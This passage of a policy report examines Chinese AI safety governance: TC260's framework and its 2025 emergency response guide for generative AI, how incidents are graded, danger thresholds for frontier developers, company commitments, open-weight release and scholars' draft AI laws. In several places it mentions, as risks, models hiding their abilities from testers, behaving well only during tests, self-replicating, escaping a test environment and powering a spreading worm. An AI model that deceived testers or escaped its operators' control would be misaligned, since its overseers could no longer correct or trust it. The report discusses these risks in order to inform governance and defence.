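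Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the Framework was mainly for a domestic audience, after considering whether it was diplomacy. China released it at a domestic event and used the United Nations meetings the following week to promote a different initiative. The Framework could still be seen as diplomacy because its versions come with an English translation and TC260 presented the first as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 3.0 came out at the same domestic event as version 2.0, but its reference to WAICO gives it a slightly stronger diplomatic purpose.

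Agreement among experts does not bind any company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by scientists from many countries, lists version 2.0 among voluntary guidance. Wen compared version 3.0 to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, and added that following it could win users' trust, which gives companies some reason to read it. But phrases such as "extreme situations" and "a certain threshold" are too vague for a company to judge whether it has complied.

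Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre who is involved in the project, has acknowledged similar gaps. Wang told CCTV News that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Wang did not mention tests for weapons knowledge or resistance to shutdown.

All versions of the framework put development and safety on an equal footing in their opening principles, and version 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), so the warning about self-improving AI shouldn't be read as a sign that China wants to slow down. In the same month, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that countries coordinate the pace of frontier AI development. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm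 Omdia, who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su is an outside analyst, but nothing in version 3.0's principles suggests otherwise.

Sheehan and Singer leave open how the party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, but what happened to three proposals from version 1.0 gives a partial answer. Labelling of AI-generated content, which is closely related to control of information, became a mandatory standard. Emergency planning became a non-binding practice guide. Registration of AI systems above a capability threshold has not become a rule.

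## The 2025 guide to emergency response for generative AI services

TC260's practice guide on AI emergencies, the 生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南, tells companies how to prepare for, grade and contain incidents involving their AI services, and when to report them. Zhang and colleagues describe it as China's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI.

TC260 released the draft on 18 December 2024 and took comments for less than two weeks, according to the *China* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the final text to 15 September 2025, the day version 2.0 of the Governance Framework came out. TC260 published the guide a week later.

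The guide is advisory and ranks below even a recommended national standard (GB/T). TC260's secretariat issues practice guides itself, whereas a GB/T standard needs approval from the national standards authorities. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a later draft practice guide on the security of AI applications, describes such guides in its foreword as "standards-related technical documents" (标准相关技术文件) that publicise standards and help people apply them.

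Companies still have some reason to follow the guide. TC260 wrote it to help implement the 2023 Interim Measures, and Yin and colleagues present it as practical detail on how to meet the duty to stop unlawful output and correct the model. They also expect companies that can show reasonable controls to have a stronger defence if regulators take action against them. Because of its link to the Interim Measures, the guide addresses providers of AI services and the departments that handle incidents, but not laboratories that only use their models internally.

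### Three types of incident or ten

The guide takes its categories from GB/T 20986-2023, a recommended standard for classifying and grading all kinds of cybersecurity incidents. Its 2007 predecessor had seven categories, which the national cybersecurity plan still uses. The 2023 standard has ten: malicious programs, cyberattacks, data security, information content, equipment failures, improper operation, security hazards (安全隐患), abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other".

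English-language accounts differ on how many of these the guide adopts. *AI Safety in China #23* lists three types of incident, as does Werner's blog post on the draft, *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (2024). Zhang and colleagues count ten, as does MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) largely resolves the disagreement. By its account, the guide follows the classification in section 5.1 of GB/T 20986 and names content, data and cyberattack incidents "among others". A provider can therefore use all ten categories, but the guide singles out three:

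- content security incidents, in which a model produces information that existing AI standards treat as illegal or harmful;
- data security incidents, such as leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data;
- cyberattacks on the service, such as tampering with a model or flooding it with requests until it stops working.

The other seven categories matter for unusual failures. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records by mistake, that might count as a data incident or as abnormal behaviour, and a company that had prepared only for the three named types might have no plan for it.

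### The grading scale

A provider grades an incident on three dimensions, which also come from GB/T 20986. The first is the importance of the affected service or data, which is high for a model that helps run a power grid, for example, or for medical records. The second is business loss, or damage to the operations of the provider or its customers. The third is social harm, which covers effects on national security, public order and the public.

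The result is one of four levels, which have the same names as those in the national cybersecurity plan. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of level one, the most serious, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of level two. In Werner's account of the draft, tampered models and harmful content that disrupt public safety could also be level-one incidents.

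Importance can be judged before anything goes wrong, but business loss and social harm mostly depend on what has already happened. These two criteria therefore work well enough for a leak but badly for a danger discovered before it causes harm.

### What a provider should do

Under the guide, providers do most of the work before an incident. They write a response strategy and separate plans for different types and levels of incident, set up a response team, decide who must be told as a problem gets worse, train staff and hold drills. For these management preparations, the guide refers providers to GB/T 20985.1-2017, an older general standard on managing security incidents. The technical preparations include a knowledge base of risks, libraries of keywords and test questions, secure system settings, and arrangements with outside organisations that could help.

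The provider then uses automated tools to monitor the running service's inputs, outputs, model parameters and network traffic, and to alert staff to anything suspicious. The parameters are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so an unexplained change in them could reveal tampering before users notice strange answers.

Once an alert is confirmed, the team assesses and grades the incident, activates the matching plan and investigates the cause. It can suspend the service, which takes effect at once, or retrain the model, which takes longer and may not remove the fault. The team tests the service before restoring it. Afterwards, the provider audits its own response, shares the lessons and updates its plans and training.

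Sources differ on when providers should report incidents immediately. Digital Policy Alert says that they should do so for incidents at level three and above, and report lesser ones routinely. Yin and colleagues describe a narrower rule, which requires immediate reporting when level-three incidents occur five times within 24 hours and affect more than 10,000 users. The two accounts are compatible if these thresholds apply only to level three and providers must always report level-one and level-two incidents immediately, but Digital Policy Alert's summary does not mention separate thresholds for level three.

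A company would be unwise to rely on the narrower version because, according to Yin and colleagues, the four-hour deadline in the CAC's binding 2025 measures applies to a single "relatively severe" data breach.

### Three invented incidents

The three cases below are hypothetical, and the levels are estimates based on the guide's dimensions and published examples.

| Incident | Type | Importance | Business loss | Social harm | Probable level |
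|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A counselling chatbot leaks two million users' conversations | Data security | High | Moderate | Serious | Two |
| Poisoned data makes a medical model recommend overdoses | Data security, cyberattack or content | High | Low at first | Low at first, then serious | Three or four, rising to two or one |
| A test finds that an unreleased model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus | No clear type | Unclear | None | None yet | None, or four |

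Suppose a software fault exposes users' conversations about their illnesses, debts and affairs for two days. This is close to the guide's example of a level-two incident. The provider fixes the fault, suspends the service, reports to the regulators and checks who downloaded the conversations. The Personal Information Protection Law separately requires it to tell the authorities and the people affected what leaked, why, what harm could follow and what it has done in response. The provider need not tell users if its measures effectively prevent harm, but that would be difficult to show once strangers had copied the conversations.

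In this case, the emergency guide adds little to existing data law except a rehearsed procedure. The guide works well here because the damage is visible and familiar.

Suppose someone plants false documents in the training data of a model that rural clinics use, so that it recommends three times the safe dose of a heart drug. *AI Safety in China #23* lists data poisoning under data security and model tampering under cyberattacks, while the bad advice could count as harmful content. The 2024 draft included a similar case, in which a provider had to stop misleading medical information from spreading. The classification may affect which team takes charge, but the first steps are the same: suspending the service, restoring a clean version and warning the clinics.

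The level is harder to settle. On the first day, the service is running normally, business loss is close to zero, and the clinics have reported two odd prescriptions. A team that graded only the known damage would choose level three or four. A week later, with patients in intensive care, the same fault would be level two or one. The team should therefore grade the incident by how many patients may have received the advice, not by how many are known to be ill.

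Responsibility could also be unclear if a small company had built the medical service on another developer's model. In guidance reported in National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau said that a company offering the public a service based on a filed model is itself a provider and must itself register and assess the service. The bureau added that filing "is not proof of safety" (不是安全证明).

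Suppose a developer's own testers find that volunteers without scientific training can use a new model to plan the growth of a dangerous virus. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and there has been no leak, attack or publication of unlawful content.

The closest category in GB/T 20986 is probably "security hazards", which covers flaws that an attacker could exploit, though a model's skill in biology is not a flaw in the usual sense. Even if the developer accepted the category, the grade would be very low. The service does not exist yet, so its importance is unclear, and business loss and social harm are zero. Releasing the model to the public would raise the score for importance, but the scores for business loss and social harm would stay at zero until someone misused it.

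Other Chinese plans have the same difficulty. MIIT's trial plan for data security incidents defines an incident as an event that has "caused harm" (造成危害) to national security, the public interest, or the rights of people or organisations. The Emergency Response Law is better suited to warning signs because it also covers events that may cause harm.

The guide's monitoring and early-warning stage covers suspicious activity in a running service, so a careful laboratory test would not trigger any of its alarms. The scale cannot rate a dangerous capability as a serious warning. TC260 could fix this by adding a dimension for the harm that could plausibly follow, so that a model able to help cause an epidemic would rank high even if nobody was ill. TC260 would then need to specify which test results met that standard.

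### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The guide does mention one dangerous capability. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the guide's examples of content security incidents include an AI service "sharing cyberattack, hacking, or data theft techniques". Zhang and colleagues go slightly further and list AI-generated cyberattacks among the incidents the guide covers.

Treating help with hacking as a content problem means relying on the usual remedies for unlawful content, such as blocking similar requests. These would reduce casual misuse of a public chatbot, but the provider would not learn from them how capable the model was at hacking. The severity dimensions also fit poorly, because attack code can do great damage after reaching one competent criminal, whereas a fake news story does more harm as more people read it.

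*AI Safety in China #23* finds no references to biological misuse or loss of control in the guide. Instructions for making a pathogen could still count as harmful content, which the guide defines by existing AI standards. No similar category covers loss of control, and suspending a service, the guide's quickest remedy, would not affect copies of a model on servers outside the provider's control.

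The guide's purpose is a more likely explanation for the omission than ignorance of the subject. The guide implements rules for public AI services, and those rules mainly concern what the services tell people. TC260 knew about the risk of loss of control, because it made preventing it a governing principle in version 2.0 of the Governance Framework, which has the same date as the final guide.

The emergency guide addresses more than content control, but Chinese cybersecurity rules already covered most of the other risks it includes. Two of its three named incident types are ordinary data protection and cybersecurity, and a provider that followed it would be better prepared for a stolen database or a sabotaged model. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) emphasizes content in its headline, but notes in the article that the guide also deals with cyberattacks.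 CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) judges that China's generative AI standards as a group reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

### Whether the guide builds capacity for worse emergencies

*AI Safety in China #23* defends the guide, arguing that even if it deals with familiar risks, companies that follow it will gain response teams, procedures and contacts with regulators that they could later use for frontier risks.

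In the first hour of any AI emergency, someone has to answer the phone, find the engineers who understand the system and have the authority to switch off a profitable service. A company that has rehearsed those steps for a data leak will manage them faster if a model starts attacking other networks. Monitoring model parameters and traffic could also help detect stolen weights or an agent making unexpected connections, if the company extended it to internal systems.

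But much of what the guide recommends that companies build would not carry over. A library of forbidden keywords won't reveal that a model is hiding its abilities from testers. Retraining may not help against a model that has learned to behave well during tests. And a response team can act only once somebody recognises an emergency, and the guide's grading scale is weakest at helping people do that.

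The defence also assumes that companies turn guidance into working capacity. The police ministry's 2026 inspections of filed and registered AI models and services give reason to doubt this. According to National Business Daily, the ministry's cybersecurity bureau found that most operators still concentrated their protective resources on "making models say fewer wrong things" (让模型少说错话) and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data. The bureau said the most common forms of sham compliance were unused security equipment and unenforced rules.

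The published account contains no figures and does not mention emergency drills, so it is only indirect evidence about the guide. But the companies had already been through filing or registration, and the guide had been out for more than a year. If they neglected rules that the police could enforce, they may well have neglected voluntary drills too. The bureau gave them a reason to improve by warning that a written rule may count as evidence of poor management if there is no proof that anyone has carried it out. An emergency plan that a company never rehearsed could presumably also be used against it.

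### The standards roadmap and the turn to agents

TC260 wrote the guide as part of a broader programme. In January 2025 it released a draft roadmap, the "AI Safety Standards System", which listed existing and future technical standards for implementing the Governance Framework, according to Zhang and colleagues. The draft practice guide on AI applications followed in January 2026. Its drafters came from technology companies, banks, hospital regulators, and broadcasting and transport bodies, and they included the big data centre of the Ministry of Emergency Management. That ministry has had little visible role in AI rules, so its involvement is useful, even though the draft covers the security of applications in general.

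In 2026 the focus shifted to agents. After the OpenClaw warnings and TC260's report on agent threats, the national standards authorities approved a project for a mandatory standard, Basic Requirements for Agent Application Security (智能体应用安全基本要求). The announcement appears in Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), reprinted from a telecoms industry newspaper. The CAC oversees the project, and China Mobile, CNCERT and an electronics standards institute lead the drafting.

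According to the announcement, risk has spread from the content a system produces to the actions it takes by itself, and the risks it names are information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention. This moves more clearly beyond content security than anything in the emergency guide. The standard would also have more force than the guide, since regulators are to use it for supervision, market access and technical testing. However, project approval is only the start of the process, and the planned standard covers agents offered to the public, so an agent that a developer used only for its own research would again be outside the rules.

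Experts have begun to connect AI agents with emergency response. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer at MIIT, said in July 2026 that the risk had grown from "technical faults" to "decisions out of control" (决策失控), as *Economic Daily*'s *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) reported. The newspaper's reporters added that because agents can act by themselves, a flaw anywhere could quickly set off a chain reaction across networks and industries, which would demand more of emergency responders. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who spoke at the same conference, argued that responding to attacks one by one would always be too slow against groups of attacking agents. He wanted defences that predict attacks and interrupt those in progress. By that standard, a procedure in which a human team meets, grades an incident and selects a plan may be too slow.

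Some technical standards could help indirectly. GB/Z 185-2026, a series on connecting agents, provides for identity codes, accounts and credentials, according to Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026). Reliable identities could help investigators find the company responsible for a misbehaving agent more quickly, but agents that had escaped their operators or been built by criminals would be the least likely to carry them. Yicai also reports that officials are coordinating 146 national AI standards projects, including some on AI safety in emergency management. The emergency management projects appear to concern AI that emergency services use rather than emergencies that AI causes.

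China has also helped draft international guidance on the subject of the 2025 guide. The ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) is a draft that MIIT and another Chinese organisation submitted in August to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. It covers the management of security incidents in generative AI services, almost the same subject as the 2025 guide, though that guide came from TC260 rather than a ministry. In November, China's market regulator announced that China and several other countries had jointly drafted an international standard on responding to the risks of generative AI. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) names deepfakes and model "poisoning" as the risks behind the proposal, and both fall within the 2025 guide's scope.

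## Danger thresholds for frontier developers

If a developer finds that its unreleased model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, it has almost no basis for grading the finding under TC260's emergency guide, because nobody has been hurt and no service has failed. Zhang and colleagues propose that preparation begin with tests for such capabilities. Chinese regulators would require frontier developers to run these tests and to decide in advance on thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one. The proposal has no official status.

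### How a threshold policy would work

Such a plan is called a frontier safety policy. Its core is a commitment to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide an untrained person through making a toxin, the company will guard the model's weights more closely and delay release until testers can no longer extract the instructions. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Zhang and colleagues draw on Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2024 that companies and governments can prepare this way without first agreeing whether the danger is close.

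Frontier safety policies would cover prevention and monitoring, the first two of the four phases in China's emergency law. Developers would write down thresholds and safeguards as part of prevention, and test models at set intervals as part of monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare this testing to the seismic network that gives early warning of earthquakes. The tests could be questions about dangerous knowledge, long tasks that a model carries out with tools, or "uplift" studies, which measure how much further people get with a model than with other available tools. Zhang and colleagues also want cloud companies to watch for models replicating without permission.

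Zhang and colleagues would bring all this into Chinese regulation through the existing registration of generative AI services. Providers already submit documents and test for the 31 risks in GB/T 45654. They would also have to submit a safety policy, with several thresholds above the model's current abilities, and run tests for catastrophic risks. In a February 2024 version of its security requirements, TC260 told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, but it left these out of the 2025 list.

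Registration would not cover models that companies use only internally. Zhang and colleagues also suggest putting the duty in a future AI law, which could cover these models. They accept that thresholds work only for dangers that someone has anticipated and can measure, and that a policy is of little use if the tests are poor or the company ignores it.

### Incident deadlines abroad

Zhang and colleagues see the European Union, California and New York converging on similar policies, together with deadlines for reporting incidents. The table adds the Chinese cybersecurity measures for comparison.

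| Text | Force | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding duties | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
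| | | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, taking effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity reporting measures | Binding since 1 November 2025 | Cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for other operators |

Zhang and colleagues mention only the 24-hour deadline in California's SB 53, which makes the law's usual deadline seem shorter than it is. China's deadlines are the shortest in the table, but they apply to harm to networks and data.

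A worrying test result would not normally trigger any of these deadlines. The foreign texts cover such results through written safety frameworks. Companies that sign the EU code must define at least one capability level that no current model has reached and estimate when their models will reach it, so that authorities can plan. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

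Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections since 2 August 2026. She objects that companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. China would have the same problem if it let developers set their own thresholds, an option that Zhang and colleagues leave open. Official thresholds would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to keep revising them as models and tests changed.

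### The yellow and red lines

China already has a detailed set of thresholds that regulators could use. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which developers can adopt voluntarily. A second version followed in July 2026. The framework defines red lines as outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines as early warnings that a model may be approaching a red line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduced the yellow line as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's.

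Models fall into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model routinely, with continued monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. To place a model in a zone, assessors consider where people will use it (the deployment environment), who or what could cause harm (the threat source), and what the model can do (the enabling capability).

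For biological risk, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". For example, the threat source might be a small group with some laboratory training that can find a published protocol but cannot work out why its cultures keep dying. The enabling capability is the model's ability to find the mistake, and the deployment environment determines whether anyone would notice the group's questions. A company hosting the model could notice them and close the account, but nobody would be monitoring a copy on the group's own computer.

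Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models against these thresholds. Its researchers measured how well 18 models from Chinese and American companies and France's Mistral could find errors in laboratory protocols, what they knew about hazardous biology, and how often they refused to share that knowledge. None crossed a red line for any risk. For biological and chemical risks, however, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and they said firmer conclusions would need more detailed study.

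This result is hard to act on. Thirteen of the 18 models were open, so their developers could no longer control who used them. The tests also measured the models' knowledge and skill, not whether a novice with a model would succeed in a laboratory. Measuring that would require an uplift study. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February 2026 and covered five risks, but not biology.

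Even so, the framework handles the case of the novice and the virus much better than the emergency guide does. The developer would have to decide before release whether its model had crossed a line, and the absence of victims would not lower the grade. The framework's red lines also extend well beyond content security, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control as well as large-scale manipulation.

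### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen companies signed the AI Industry Alliance's AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. They included Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and iFlytek, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. According to Concordia AI, they promised to set up dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent, and research frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots. They also promised to assess models before public release and to fix vulnerabilities promptly.

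An updated version appeared in July 2025 at a World AI Conference session convened by CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI institutions. Five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed it. The update added a promise to assess more closely how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in high-risk settings. Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but it could equally refer to fraud committed with new products.

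Both sets of commitments cover much more than content, but neither is binding. The 2024 text also puts less emphasis on danger thresholds than the international commitments made in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories in Seoul promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 signatories worldwide, including all three Chinese companies, had not published their promised safety frameworks by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese.

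Publishing a policy does not guarantee much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave low scores to twelve published frameworks and found many of their commitments vague. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that leading Western developers had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause at red lines. Zhang and colleagues take Anthropic's retreat as a reason to make such policies compulsory. It is a good reason, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. A rule would hold back all the companies it covered, though a Chinese rule would not bind American developers.

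### Tests and releases in practice

CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, asked the 2024 signatories to describe their safety teams and test sets by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. A Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence, but it has not released the results, so outsiders cannot judge how the models performed or whether the tests were sound.

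CAICT has been more open with its own tests. Its November 2025 report contained the first full results of its security tests on coding models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT invited companies to register their models for assessment in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could choose not to register.

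Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform measures models from 15 developers, whether or not the developers volunteer. It gives each model a Risk Index for each of four risks: cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss of control. The GPT and Claude families are highly capable, but their scores have stayed low, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index recorded had risen by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risk, 31 percent for cyber offence and 17 percent for chemical risk. The report on the first quarter of 2026, which Concordia AI published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia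 AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Part of that jump may come from changes to the platform, so comparing the August figures directly with those of 2025 is risky. No Chinese rule required a developer to respond to the jump or an agency to issue a warning. Concordia AI helped write the thresholds it advocates and supplies much of the English-language evidence on Chinese practice, so a second independent monitor would be valuable.

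Some developers have started to act more cautiously on their own. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026, citing dual-use risk, since the same abilities can serve defenders and attackers. Selected security partners tested the model first in controlled settings, then more users gained access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the best Chinese example of a developer changing a release because of a dangerous capability. In October, Concordia AI reported that the developer of the Kimi models had restricted cyber offence and that ByteDance had created a new safety department. These steps are useful but voluntary, and each company could decide differently next time.

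### Open weights after a threshold is crossed

Staged release helps only until the weights are published, because a developer cannot recall them if it later discovers that the model has crossed a threshold. Concordia AI and Z.AI address this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary companion to the yellow and red lines. Many of the usual yellow-zone safeguards, such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests, stop working once users run the model on their own machines.

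They propose that, before release, an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Testers should also measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after retraining it, because retraining easily removes safety training. Even advanced methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have failed after researchers retrained the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable, though users can still give that material back to the model.

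Under these rules, developers can fully release green-zone models, must restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and must hold back red-zone models. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend "ecosystem-level responses". Hosting sites could remove the model and warn users, for example, but neither step would affect copies already downloaded. An emergency plan for open models would therefore have to protect the likely targets, for instance by patching networks or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

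The case for releasing anyway rests on marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. If equally capable models are already cheap and easy to get, one more adds little risk, and defenders can use it too. This argument is sound for a single model, but as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, a series of releases that each look acceptable can add up to a large increase in risk. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, the baseline keeps rising and they may never find a reason to stop.

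Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. A June 2026 demonstration described in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) gives some reason to reconsider. University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A person would have to launch such a worm, so this would not be a model escaping by itself, but once the worm was spreading, the model's developer could not stop it by suspending a service or closing an account.

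## Scholars' draft AI laws

A statute would be the surest way to make Chinese frontier developers' voluntary safety commitments compulsory. Legal scholars have been drafting one since 2023, when the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law. The announcement came a few months after ChatGPT became popular, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The scholars' drafts have no legal force, but they show what duties an AI law could impose before and during an emergency.

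### The two main drafts

Zhou Hui, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, leads the group that drafts the Model AI Law (人工智能示范法). The group released version 1.0 in August 2023, and DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) includes the original and an English translation. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) dates version 1.1 to 7 September. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that by version 2.0, in April 2024, the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and included government advisers on AI legislation. Version 3.0 came out in March 2025.

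The other main text is the scholars' draft (学者建议稿) of March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led the group of seven that wrote it. One member, Cheng Ying, works at CAICT.

The Model Law would create a "negative list" of AI products and services. A company would need a permit to develop or provide anything on the list, while providers of everything else would only have to file with regulators. Under Article 23, regulators would draw up the list based on how important a system is and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, stole or misused it. This test covers a model that terrorists could use to design a pathogen, but it fits loss of control poorly because a model that evades its operator may do harm without anyone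 attacking or misusing it.

The scholars' draft places extra duties on "critical AI" rather than using a negative list. Critical AI includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's lives or freedom, and large foundation models.

The Model Law articles cited below are from version 1.0. Version 3.0 kept the permit system and did little to refine the earlier proposals on safety, according to AI Safety in China.

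### Who would report, and how fast

| | Model Law 1.0 (2023) | Scholars' draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers (Article 34) | Developers and providers (Articles 43 and 56) |
| What they report | Any security incident: how it happened, its reach, the remedies and a contact | Major incidents, or any incident involving critical AI |
| To whom | The authority in charge, and users | The AI oversight department |
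| How fast | Promptly (及时) | Promptly |
| Fine for refusing to correct a breach | Up to 1 million yuan | Up to 1 million yuan |
| Fine in serious cases | Up to 50 million yuan or 4 percent of the previous year's revenue | Up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover |
| Left blank | What counts as an incident; the deadline; severity levels | What counts as an incident, and as a major one; the deadline; severity levels |

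Unlike the California and New York laws, neither draft sets a reporting deadline in hours or days. The scholars' draft leaves the reporting procedure to State Council departments, and the Model Law refers to "relevant national regulations". If an AI failure also counted as a cybersecurity incident, the deadlines in the CAC's 2025 reporting measures would presumably apply.

Suppose a company in Chengdu builds a hospital records agent on a Beijing developer's model, and the agent deletes patients' files. The Model Law would require the Chengdu company to report to the authorities, inform the hospitals and notify the developer, which would have to evaluate the problem immediately. If the fault arose during development, the developer would also have to alert every other provider and suspend or withdraw (暂停或下架) the product until it had solved the problem. This resembles a product recall and would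 protect hospitals whose agents had not failed yet. The scholars' draft would require both companies to report to the authorities, which makes it harder for either to hide the incident, but it has no equivalent recall procedure.

The Model Law's procedure works less well for a model that nobody outside the company uses. If an unreleased model broke out of its test environment, the developer would have to contain it and notify the providers. But the model would have no providers, and Article 34 requires only providers to report to the authorities. The scholars' draft avoids this problem by requiring developers to report major incidents too.

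The drafts do not define an incident, which matters most for warning signs. The Model Law uses one Chinese term, *anquan shijian* (安全事件), which its translators render as "security incident" in Article 34 and "safety/security incidents" in Article 51. A hack would qualify under either translation. It is much less clear whether an incident would include a case in which a model hid its abilities from testers but harmed no one.

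Both drafts set light penalties for a first failure to report. The authorities would order a correction, issue a warning and confiscate any illegal income. They would fine the company only if it refused to correct the problem or the case was serious. A company that reported late could argue that its report had corrected the problem. The maximum fines are still far above the one million yuan in the Emergency Response Law. For a developer with annual revenue of 10 billion yuan, a fine of 4 percent would be 400 million yuan.

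The Model Law's penalties in Article 61 also apply only to breaches of Articles 34 to 51, which leaves out the duty to test a system before release (Article 33) and orders to suspend risky work (Article 54). This may be a numbering mistake, since Article 63 seems to contain one too. It deals with working without a permit but cites Article 32, on answering questions from the public, when it presumably should cite the permit rule in Article 24.

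### Emergency plans and the power to stop a system

The scholars' draft has the fuller emergency system. Article 56 requires developers and providers of critical AI to write an emergency plan. When an incident occurs, they must activate the plan immediately, take remedial measures and report. Article 62 adds drills for providers of critical AI. Article 63 requires the oversight departments to collect and share risk information, issue warnings, write their own emergency plan and hold regular drills. If China enacted these provisions, the government would have to write the AI emergency plan it lacks.

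The government's plan would grade incidents by "factors such as the degree of harm and scope of impact". Like TC260's emergency guide, it would handle dangerous capabilities poorly unless officials added potential harm to the factors, which the phrase "such as" would allow.

The Model Law requires less preparation. The national AI authority must set up systems for risk monitoring, early warning and incident response (Article 51). Article 25 requires a company seeking a permit to have an "emergency response mechanism suited to the risks" (与风险相适应的人工智能应急处置机制), but does not mention a written plan or drills.

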